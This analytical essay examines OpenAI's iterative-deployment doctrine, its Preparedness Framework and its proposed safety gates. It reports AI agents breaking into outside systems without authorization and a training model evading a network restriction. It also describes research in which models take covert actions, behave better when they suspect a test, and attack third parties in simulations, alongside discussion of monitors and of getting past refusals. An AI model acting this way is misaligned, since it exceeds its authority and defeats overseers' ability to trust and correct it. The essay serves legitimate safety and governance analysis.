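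Under the framework's selection criteria, OpenAI tracks a capability most closely only if its severe harms would be immediate or people would have no feasible way to remedy them. A High or Critical rating therefore concerns harm that a feedback loop can't correct in time, which Christiano's definition of "low stakes" excludes.

If "low stakes" means that the models are too weak to do severe harm, then by OpenAI's measures the low-stakes period ended between July 2025 and September 1, 2026. The later date is better supported because it rests on a finding rather than a precaution. On that date, OpenAI wrote that failures of alignment and control "can have more serious effects" than before.

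### The reply from restricted access

A defender can answer that a rating describes what a model could do without restrictions. Actual harm also depends on who can use the model, for what, and under which safeguards. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. GPT-6 Cyber is open only to approved users, and individual researchers need an invitation, identity checks and a physical security key. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

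This is a good reply, because people do handle explosives and dangerous viruses under controls that keep the expected harm low. But it changes the reason for thinking the stakes are low. In early 2025 a failed safeguard didn't matter much, because the model could not do severe harm. By September 2026 OpenAI was relying on the safeguards to prevent such harm.

A refusal rate of 91.5% isn't enough for that. If ten attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI's other safeguards, including automatic filters and closer monitoring of risky accounts, should catch many persistent attackers. The stakes depend on how all the safeguards perform together.

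Restrictions on customers also don't prevent a model from causing harm on its own. OpenAI lists this as a separate danger and says it applies during internal development as well as after release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were working for OpenAI. The company has other defences, such as isolated training environments and a central system called Control Room. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that Control Room can stop OpenAI's research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, which doesn't include the time needed to notice the problem.

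Restricting access has drawbacks too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits the limits will block some legitimate work on fixing flaws. The limits also slow learning, because a few hundred approved users produce far fewer trials than the public does. When OpenAI restricts access to keep harm low, it gives up some of the learning from wide use that is one of its main reasons for deploying at all.

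### Altman's line between bad and catastrophic

In an October 2026 interview with Politico, Altman accepted some hacks and scams in exchange for broad access, but not truly catastrophic risks such as a serious loss of control over AI. He expects people to do "orders of magnitude more" good than bad, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks*, published in The Standard.

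Altman was arguing against letting a single company control the most powerful AI and decide how to share its benefits, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". His reasoning has some force, because concentrated power could be very hard to reverse. A policy that prevented every scam by putting one company in charge might therefore raise the stakes.

On Altman's view, a fake invoice is clearly an acceptable harm and an engineered pandemic clearly isn't. Cyberattacks are harder to classify because some could be acceptable and others not. Altman counts "major hacks" among the harms he accepts, but Gülen (2026) reports that in April Altman warned of a "world-shaking" cyberattack that open-source AI models could make possible within a year. He didn't say how large a major hack has to be before it becomes a catastrophe.

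OpenAI's definition of severe harm could provide a numerical threshold for "low stakes", but that threshold is very high. An attack on hospitals that killed 500 people, or one that cost $50 billion, would fall below it, though few people would accept either in exchange for broad access.

"Loss of control" poses another difficulty because it describes how something happened rather than how much damage it did. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI could accept every fact in these allegations and still deny that any incident was "serious" in Altman's sense. Without a definition of "serious", a court or a reader can't tell whether events have already crossed the line he drew.

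The line must also specify a probability. Scams are certain to happen, whereas a catastrophe may never happen, and no company can reduce its probability to zero. When Altman calls catastrophic risks unacceptable, he must therefore mean risks above some level, perhaps one in a thousand a year or one in a million. Two people who both reject catastrophic risk could set thresholds that differ by a factor of a thousand, and so disagree about whether to release the same model.

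### A ceiling, a clock and an end date

OpenAI could turn "relatively low" into a claim about a stated year. The figures below are illustrations, and OpenAI would have to justify its own:

- **Harm ceiling:** no single failure causes more than $100 million in losses or more than 10 deaths or serious injuries. All failures together stay below ten times those amounts.
- **Time to reverse:** OpenAI and the people affected undo the damage from every serious failure within 30 days of its start, apart from deaths and injuries, which the ceiling covers. For a break-in, this means closing the hole, telling the owner and replacing any stolen passwords.
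- **Ending events:** the low-stakes period is over as soon as any event on a published list occurs.

The list might contain four events:

1. OpenAI or an outside evaluator finds that a model meets the Critical level in any tracked category.
2. An AI system breaks into another organization without instructions to do so, and OpenAI takes more than a day to discover it.
3. Someone steals a model rated High or Critical. The thief could copy it indefinitely, so nobody could take it back.
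4. OpenAI's monitors catch less than 90% of the misbehaviour that testers deliberately plant.

The last event gives a numerical form to an idea that OpenAI now supports. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed that the first industry-wide capability threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

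From what is publicly known, the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins appear to have stayed under the ceiling. The deaths that families attribute to ChatGPT would need independent investigation before anyone could count them. The Medicare case would have broken the 30-day limit, because OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government. Under the second event, it would also have ended the low-stakes period in June 2026, although OpenAI could have known this only after finding the intrusion. Astra's Critical rating would have ended the period on September 1 in any case.

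If the low-stakes period ended, OpenAI could still release models, but it could no longer cite low stakes as a reason to do so. It would have to show that its safeguards limit the harm from a dangerous model. OpenAI has begun to accept that burden for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes a "new era" in which developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

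OpenAI could object that the first event discourages honest ratings, because OpenAI assigns the ratings itself and would lose an argument for release by calling a model Critical. For this reason, the list also counts a finding by an outside evaluator. OpenAI could also propose a different event, such as its first release of a Critical model without access restrictions, as long as it proposes the event before it has a Critical model.

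## What counts as "careful iteration"

Once a model can do severe harm, the case for releasing it depends largely on how carefully its developer proceeds. OpenAI promised "careful iteration" in 2023 without defining it. A definition would have to settle:

- how much more capable one model may be than the last
- what a model has to pass before OpenAI takes the next step (the gate)
- who decides whether it has passed
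- who may change the gate, and when

Until OpenAI settles these points, people can read almost anything it does as careful. If it releases a model, it is learning from contact with reality, and if it holds one back, it is being cautious. But the two outcomes can't both be evidence of care. Let C be the claim that OpenAI iterates carefully. Then

P(C) = P(C | hold) × P(hold) + P(C | release) × P(release)

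Anyone who would become more confident in C if OpenAI held back a model should become slightly less confident if OpenAI releases it, because their confidence today is a weighted average of what it would be after each outcome. Suppose someone is 60% confident in C and thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI will hold back its next model, which would raise their confidence to 75%. A release then has to lower their confidence to about 56%, because (0.60 − 0.20 × 0.75) / 0.80 ≈ 0.56.

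Counting a release against a company seems unfair if the model was safe to release. A gate, meaning a test the model must pass before release, avoids this because the company is judged careless for releasing a model that failed, but not for releasing one that passed.

### What the Preparedness Framework fixes

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the closest thing it has to a test that models must pass before release. In the first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI wrote that it was "becoming even more careful" as its systems got closer to AGI. The second version dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI added a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for legal requirements in California and the EU, but kept the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

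Under the 2025 version, OpenAI runs automated tests on each covered model and compares the results with scores it set in advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical level, and assesses the safeguards. It then makes a recommendation to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone he designates.

| Question | What the framework fixes | What it leaves to judgement |
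|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and agents that are a "substantial increase" in capability, even if only staff use them | How large a "substantial" increase is |
| When does a model reach a level? | Written descriptions of High and Critical, and test scores set in advance | How to weigh the scores against all the other evidence |
| What does High require? | Adequate safeguards before release, and a list of security practices | When safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
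| What does Critical require? | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | What they are, and what counts as specifying them |
| Who decides? | Leadership, though the board can reverse its decisions | When the board should step in |
| Who may change the framework? | Leadership, after the advisory group's recommendation | Whether a change may apply to a model already under assessment |

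The framework doesn't limit the size of a capability step. Its clearest number on pace is in the Critical level for self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and this pace lasts for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, since nobody could confirm it until the pace had lasted that long. The level's leading indicator, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", has no number.

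The standard for safeguards depends mostly on the phrase "sufficiently minimize". AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the phrase "doesn't really say anything", because it would fit any level of danger equally well. This is slightly too harsh, since OpenAI commits to choosing a way to measure each safeguard and an "efficacy threshold" for it. But it chooses these for each deployment, and the framework gives only examples of measures, such as how long the company takes to block a newly discovered way around a model's refusals, without setting a time limit.

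OpenAI can also use its discretion to be more cautious. The Critical level for hacking refers to flaws in "many" well-protected systems, but when OpenAI gave Astra that rating, its main examples were one browser and one operating system. It could have avoided the stricter requirements by arguing that two systems aren't "many".

### The clause about rivals

The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable protection. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this provision. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

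The requirement to acknowledge the change is good because outsiders would know that OpenAI had used the clause. There is also a sensible argument for the clause itself. If attackers can already get a dangerous capability elsewhere, strict limits on OpenAI's model may mainly burden defenders.

The clause replaces a fixed standard with a comparison, which lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards when a rival's are weaker. Suppose OpenAI normally requires monitors that catch 95% of attempted misuse, and a rival releases a similar model whose monitors catch 60%. OpenAI could then lower its own requirement to 61% and still be more protective. If another rival released a model whose monitors caught 40%, the minimum would fall again. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because once a dangerous model is available, each further one adds less danger. Several companies could each correctly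 judge that they were adding little risk while safeguards got worse across the industry.

### What the framework requires and what it permits

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined how much the framework requires anyone to do. They used affordance theory, which comes from psychology and studies how an object's features make actions easier or harder for particular people. For example, a locked door prevents entry, while a "keep out" sign only discourages it.

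Coggins and colleagues classified each of the framework's provisions for the chief executive, the advisory group and the board's Safety and Security Committee by whether it requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action. Demands and refusals are the strongest, because people can't work around them. To see which dangers the framework covers, the researchers compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks into 24 categories.

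They reached three main findings:

- The framework requests evaluation of some risks in three of the 24 categories and demands evaluation of none.
- It encourages the release of models with a "medium" ability to help cause severe harm.
- It allows the chief executive to release more dangerous models, especially if other developers do so.

The first finding results partly from the method. Coggins and colleagues point out that the framework can't force anyone to do anything because it is physically "nothing more than a PDF file". The same is true of any voluntary policy, however strict, so this can't show that OpenAI's is worse than others. The narrow coverage is also partly deliberate, since OpenAI reserves the framework for severe harms and says it handles others elsewhere.

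In the second finding, "encourages" seems too strong. Coggins and colleagues base the finding on OpenAI's decision to drop the labels "low" and "medium", which OpenAI said had played no part in how it applied the framework. The decision permits the release of such models but does little to encourage it.

The third finding is the most useful because a different policy could have done better. The chief executive appoints the advisory group, may reject its advice and can decide without it. Under the framework, the group can't "filibuster". The board's committee can review his decisions, and the full board "may reverse" them "where necessary", but neither has to review any particular release. He also has the final say on amendments to the framework, subject to the same oversight, so he can approve both a model and the standard for judging it.

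### What OpenAI held back in 2026

This was an analysis of the text. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to apply it, and it repeatedly slowed its own work.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. Greg Brockman said OpenAI had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects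 during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

On September 20 a model in training got around a network restriction and reached the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said the company had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

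The table compares these decisions with the rules that OpenAI had already published.

| Decision | Rule published beforehand | Did the rule require the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause after the Hugging Face attack | Review the safeguards if evidence shows they aren't working | No, it required only a review |
| Pause of Astra work that missed new security controls, from August 7 | Add safeguards during development if a model is likely to reach Critical, and halt until OpenAI has specified them | Yes, and it may have required a wider halt |
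| 11-day halt in September | Pause a flagged activity if staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes | Only for the run in which the breach happened |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Release no High or Critical model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | It depends on what "sufficiently" means |

The second decision came closest to following a rule. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown that followed as required by the framework.

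The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards for the Critical level, but OpenAI paused only the work that didn't meet its new controls. The framework doesn't establish whether those controls counted as the missing specification, so it's unclear whether OpenAI complied or should have stopped all development.

OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On August 18, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it rated Astra Critical under the 2025 definition and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The announcement mentions no new version of the framework. It requires the safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious hacking and to "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions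 by the model itself, but sets no threshold for meeting either requirement.

OpenAI's pauses in July and August and its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are good evidence that it will give up time and money for safety. The strength of this evidence depends on what a careless company would have done in the same position. After the Hugging Face attack, even a company that cared only about its reputation would have had strong reasons to pause, so the pauses are moderate evidence of care. The decision to shelve Astra is stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up a planned product over a problem reportedly found in its own tests.

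The pauses that no rule required also show why discretion is useful. The framework had no clause for agents breaking out of a test, and OpenAI could have complied with it by reviewing its safeguards and continuing to train. A gate should therefore set a minimum and leave the company free to be more cautious. Without a minimum, the company could continue training next time without breaking any rule.

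OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, although early tests had found GPT-6.2 Astra worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around its rules. Both decisions may have been right. The models had different faults, and a model that behaves imperfectly can still be safe enough if monitoring reliably catches its mistakes, which is a kind of argument the framework allows. But the framework contains no figure that GPT-6.1 Astra missed and GPT-6.2 Astra met, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI applied the same standard to both.

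### Safety cases before training

In September OpenAI moved part of its safety review to an earlier stage. According to Free Press Journal, Altman said the company now prepares a safety case before any major reinforcement-learning run expected to make a model meaningfully more capable, whereas older policies such as the Preparedness Framework had focused mainly on releasing finished models. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that he went further at the United Nations Security Council, arguing that developers shouldn't train an AI system unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control.

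This is an improvement, because the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and a gate at public release would have come too late to prevent it. It also gives OpenAI a definite step to take before each major run, and outsiders could ask whether OpenAI took it.

Whether a safety case can fail depends on its contents. "We have strong monitoring and believe the run is acceptably safe" would be hard to refute. "Our monitors will catch at least 95% of the violations that testers plant during this run" could turn out to be false within days. In the reported remarks, Altman also didn't say how large an expected gain makes a safety case necessary or how strong the case has to be. He stressed that "pacing" doesn't mean "stopping", so it isn't clear how much a developer that commits to pacing has to slow down.

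Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, described a firmer rule for security. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, she said researchers couldn't proceed with their work until it met the new requirements, however long that took. Such a rule makes the schedule depend on the safeguards, provided that nobody relaxes the requirements when waiting becomes expensive.

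### Caution at a later date

In 2023, Scott Alexander objected mainly to the timing of OpenAI's plan. As he read it, the company would start doing everything right "at some indefinite point when they decide AI is a threat". He thought haste in the meantime did damage even if the current chatbots were harmless, because it left less time to work out how to control dangerous systems. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031 within roughly a year, although he suspected they had overreacted.

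Scott Alexander also points out on Astral Codex Ten that a plan to move fast now and be careful later works only if the companies that rushed ahead change their behaviour once the stakes rise, and spend their lead on safety instead of on profitable products. His model for a firm trigger was an oil company that makes a legally binding promise to change course when global warming passes exactly 1.5 degrees. He left himself a reminder to check in March 2024 whether anything had come of the idea.

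OpenAI had published its first Preparedness Framework three months earlier, which answers part of his objection. It also slowed down in 2026 as its models became more dangerous, which answers another part. But OpenAI has also continued to promise caution later. In late 2026 Altman said it would be very bad if the world and AI companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four.

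In its proposals of November 2026, OpenAI tried to say when that caution begins. On November 22 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI "achieves a certain concrete milestone", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). He wanted to base the limits on perplexity and other measurements. In support, he published internal records of OpenAI's progress over several years in pre-training, the stage when a model learns to predict text.

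Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next word. A model that is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among eight possibilities has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Companies can compare their figures if they use the same text and score it the same way. The milestone is much less definite. Pachocki's example was a successor to the tools that now monitor a model's written reasoning, but International Business Times, citing Reuters, notes that he didn't specify what the milestone was, how to measure it or who would verify it.

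The same vagueness appeared in an earlier OpenAI proposal. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the leading developers might agree to limit the growth of AI capability to "a certain rate per year", but they didn't suggest a rate. The 2026 proposal at least names a quantity for the limit.

Eight days after Pachocki's post, Altman and Brockman published their essay on human control. Its two principles are "evolving limits" on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, and "sufficient safeguards" before each capability threshold. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI also promised to publish its own progress on perplexity. Outsiders can check whether it does.

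Neither principle is quantified yet. "Sufficient" has the same problem here as in the Preparedness Framework. "Evolving" may be worse, because the limits can change as confidence in safety techniques grows. A limit that rises with developers' confidence won't restrain overconfident developers, who most need restraint. A News adds that the limits could also change as human capabilities grow, so both sides of the comparison can change.

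OpenAI has reasons to want flexibility. A limit set in 2026 could be badly wrong by 2028, and the company says that its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, a burden that shared standards would spread more evenly. But developers can revise a limit between models, on a known date and by a known procedure, and still give it a definite value for each model.

### A gate that stays put

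To make "careful iteration" testable, OpenAI could publish a gate for each major model before training it. For a model with strong hacking skills, the gate might have these parts, with figures that are only illustrations:

- **Step:** the model's perplexity on an agreed text is at most 5% lower than that of the last model to pass. If training is heading for a larger jump, OpenAI stops partway and applies the gate there.
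- **Indicators and numbers:** in 3,000 runs of a decoy test, the model never attacks a system outside its assignment, and OpenAI's monitors catch at least 95% of the violations that testers plant.
- **Decision-maker:** the board's Safety and Security Committee certifies the result. The chief executive may hold back a model that has passed, but he may not release one that has failed.
- **Freeze:** nobody changes the gate between the start of the assessment and the decision.

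The claim would then be that, in a given year, OpenAI releases no model that failed its gate and changes no gate during an assessment. A single exception would refute the claim for that year.

The numbers should be chosen as carefully as the rule. If the runs are independent, observing no attacks in 3,000 runs rules out an attack rate above about 0.1% at 95% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol, which attacked decoys in 56% of OpenAI's tests, would be practically certain to fail. A model that attacked decoys in 0.07% of runs, the rate reported for GPT-6 Cyber without explicit safety instructions, would have about a 12% chance of passing (0.9993³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.12).

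But a much safer model, with a rate of 0.01%, would fail about a quarter of the time by chance. OpenAI could avoid this by planning 30,000 runs and allowing up to ten attacks. The safer model would then almost always pass, and the one at 0.07% would pass less than 1% of the time. OpenAI would have to choose the allowance before seeing any results, because otherwise it could set the limit just above the number of attacks it had counted.

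OpenAI's assessment of Astra, conducted between August 7 and September 1, shows why the freeze matters. During those weeks, OpenAI also wrote new security requirements and announced that it would rewrite the framework. It didn't change the definition of Critical, and the new requirements seem to have been stricter than the old ones. Under a freeze, OpenAI could have been just as strict by holding Astra back for extra reasons. It could still respond to a rival's reckless release by changing the gate for its next model, but not for the one under assessment.

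Sometimes a test turns out to be faulty partway through an assessment. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of hacking skill, but OpenAI worried about contamination, which usually means the model has seen some of the test material during training, so it built a new benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. That was the right response, and a freeze shouldn't prevent it. If a test in the gate is faulty, OpenAI should publish the fault and the old result, fix the test, and restart the assessment.

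## Assumptions the doctrine needs but does not state

A release gate catches only the failures that its tests look for, and OpenAI learns what to test for largely from earlier models. This works if those models' failures are a good guide to how stronger ones will fail. OpenAI argues for part of this assumption and leaves the rest unargued. Deriving a prediction from the doctrine step by step shows which premises are missing.

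### Deriving a prediction

Call the current model M₁ and the next, stronger one M₂. According to the doctrine, releasing M₁ makes M₂ safer. The derivation runs roughly like this:

1. OpenAI releases M₁.
2. M₂ doesn't make a dangerous jump beyond M₁.
3. M₁ already has most of M₂'s potential serious failures, in a milder form.
4. When M₁ fails, somebody notices.
5. OpenAI fixes the fault before M₂ comes out.
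6. The fix still works in M₂.
7. Therefore M₂ has few serious failures.
8. Without the release of M₁, OpenAI wouldn't have found those faults in time.
9. Therefore releasing M₁ made M₂ safer.

Line 7 is the observable prediction, and line 5 concerns the speed of the feedback loop. Lines 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 are auxiliary assumptions, and OpenAI openly argues only for line 2. If M₂ does fail seriously, Duhem's problem returns. The failure alone doesn't show which line was false, so a defender of the doctrine can blame any of the auxiliary assumptions instead.

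| Assumption | Excuse after a serious failure |
|---|---|
| Capabilities grow without dangerous jumps | This model was an unusually large step |
| Early failures resemble later ones | Nothing like this had ever happened before |
| Failures show themselves | The old model had the fault but gave no sign of it |
| Fixes carry over to stronger models | The fix worked on the model it was meant for |
| Deployment earns the credit | Without the earlier releases, it would have been worse |

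Any of these could be true on a given occasion. To see how much depends on them, we can turn the derivation into a product of shares. Let r be the share of M₂'s potential serious failures that M₁ already has, v the share of those that somebody notices, f the share of noticed faults that OpenAI fixes in time, and c the share of fixes that still work in M₂. Let d be the share of those working fixes that OpenAI could not have made without the release. Then

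share of failures prevented = r × v × f × c

share prevented by the release = r × v × f × c × d

With invented values of 0.9 for r, f and c, 0.8 for v and 0.3 for d, OpenAI prevents 58% of M₂'s serious failures, but the release accounts for only 17 of those 58 percentage points. The assumption about jumps has no symbol of its own because it supports r and c. After a large jump, fewer of the new model's failures have a precedent and fewer of the old fixes still work.

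### Growth without dangerous jumps

In its 2025 text on safety and alignment, OpenAI bases the doctrine on continuous progress. It calls the release of ChatGPT "a Rorschach test for many in the field" because people who expected sudden progress thought the release was bad for safety, while those who expected continuous progress saw it as a chance to learn.

If OpenAI is right about this, the release wasn't evidence for continuity, since each side interpreted it to fit what it already believed. OpenAI's evidence is that models have become steadily more useful over the years, but the derivation depends on a claim about how dangerous future models will be.

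The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes the continuity assumption in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He worries about phase changes, points at which existing precautions stop working or no longer match the threats, though he doesn't expect AI to go from useless to all-powerful in an instant. He thinks GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the reasoning model o1 and the research tool Deep Research are plausible past examples, and that the most important ones are still to come. He thinks new abilities could defeat the safety methods and at the same time make their failure far more dangerous.

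OpenAI's best reply is that it released all five systems and the damage stayed bearable, so a jump in ability need not be dangerous. Mowshowitz partly agrees. He supports iterative deployment "at the current margins", with proper precautions, and counts GPT-2 as a success for it because OpenAI tested whether the model was harmful while the company could still withdraw the model. He adds that the strategy works well only if developers also use it to learn when to stop.

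Five harmless jumps are weak evidence that the sixth will be harmless, though. If each jump independently had the same chance of doing serious harm, five without any would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as 45% per jump (1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45). The chance probably isn't the same each time, because later models can do more damage.

### A smooth curve and abilities nobody forecast

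The best numbers on continuity come from Pachocki, who in November 2026 published the measurements on which he wants to base shared limits. They are log-perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. The text is a series of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

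log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. Raising e to the power of the log-perplexity gives the ordinary perplexity. The table gives the values in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, with perplexities calculated assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
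| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model, unnamed | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | More "transformative capabilities", but Pachocki doesn't know which |

The numbers fall modestly, but the abilities in the last column differ greatly from one another. Pachocki writes that it was "not at all clear a priori" that they would appear at those levels. After the upgrade to the model at 0.76, he and his colleagues saw answers to questions they had long thought about appear one after another in a single Slack thread.

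A small improvement in a model's reliability at each step can greatly increase how often it completes a long proof. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 0.6% of such proofs. At 99% it completes 37%, and at 99.9% it completes 90%.

Averaging can also hide a change. Suppose an ability depends on one token in a thousand, and average loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 1 in a new model. The new model might then spot the key idea in a problem where the old one missed it, but overall log-perplexity would fall by only 0.004. Both calculations show that a smooth curve isn't evidence against sudden abilities, though neither proves that OpenAI's models improved in this way.

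Pachocki also lists several doubts about the curve itself. Developers use different data, the measure doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and it misses advances made after pre-training. Nobody knows how low the score can go either. As models approach that floor, he expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, the graph is weak evidence that intelligence improves continuously.

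In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the perplexity score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Reasoning models arrived in that period, so capabilities can advance a long way while the curve is flat. He also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, and the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but says OpenAI had little unseen text to test on. PYMNTS reports in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* that, according to Google DeepMind researchers, a low score doesn't prove accuracy and that, according to Microsoft's AI chief, different companies' scores aren't directly comparable.

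Forecasting would test the continuity assumption more directly than any curve. Before training M₂, OpenAI could list dangerous abilities, estimate the probability that M₂ will have each one, and give these forecasts to an outside body. It could then compare them with the results. The forecasts would need to allow for surprises, for example by including the probability that M₂ will have a dangerous ability not on the list. If the forecasts were accurate for several models in a row, OpenAI would have good reason to expect no dangerous jump from the next one. If they were repeatedly inaccurate, it could no longer excuse each failure as one unusually large step.

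### Whether early failures resemble later ones

The UK's AI Security Institute ran an experiment that bears on this, although it was studying something else. It gave OpenAI's models hacking tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked third parties outside the assignment. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software the targets use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 had a smaller set of tests.

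Supporters and critics of the doctrine can both use these figures. Sol showed a milder form of Astra's behaviour, which fits the doctrine's claim that earlier models should give warning of later failures. But anyone who had studied only GPT-5.5 would have seen no example of it, so whether a failure has a precedent depends on the size of the step. The results support small steps more than they support public release, because the institute found the behaviour in a simulation.

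To measure r, OpenAI could publish a list of the failures it has seen in M₁ before releasing M₂. Outside reviewers would later sort M₂'s serious failures into those on the list and those that are new. The descriptions on the list have to be narrow, such as "attacks a software supplier outside its assignment", because almost any failure would match a broad entry like "exceeds its instructions".

### Whether failures show themselves

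In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made the best-known argument against relying on trial and error. Engineers build something, see what goes wrong and try again, and he accepts that this approach works well in most fields. If it also works for AI, he reasons, humanity will probably survive. Most of the danger therefore lies in the cases where it doesn't work, and he thinks researchers should concentrate on those.

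The argument can hold even if iteration usually succeeds. Suppose iteration has an 80% chance of working for AI, and the risk of catastrophe is 2% if it works and 50% if it doesn't. Then the cases where iteration fails account for 86% of the total risk (0.2 × 0.5 out of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.02).

Wentworth describes several ways iteration could fail. AI might improve too fast for anyone to iterate, or a model might deliberately behave well until it's powerful enough to stop. There might also be a problem nobody thinks to look for. In his example, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage, and it works. The same design makes it easy to build a bomb, but he never asks about that, and no amount of testing the generator would reveal it. Wentworth thinks training on human approval makes things worse, because a model can earn approval by hiding a problem as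 well as by solving it.

The best reply is that this is advice about where to direct research, not an estimate of how often iteration fails. Altman has also said that iterative deployment isn't OpenAI's only safety strategy. And users do notice some of the faults that come from training on approval, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, which they noticed within days. But flattery happens in front of the user. It's much harder to catch a model that behaves well only when it thinks someone is checking.

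*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about written rules against such behaviour before it acted. In 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and covered more than 180 environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

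The researchers couldn't rule out that part of this improvement came from the model's awareness that it might be in a test. Its reasoning often mentioned this possibility, and they found evidence that the awareness affected its behaviour. Covert actions became rarer when the model thought it was being evaluated and more common when it didn't.

A model that recognizes tests could misbehave far more often than its measured rate indicates. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test and otherwise misbehaves at rate b. If it recognizes a share a of its tests, the measured rate is b × (1 − a). A measured rate of 0.4% could mean that the model recognizes no tests and misbehaves 0.4% of the time, or that it recognizes 95% of them and otherwise misbehaves 8% of the time.

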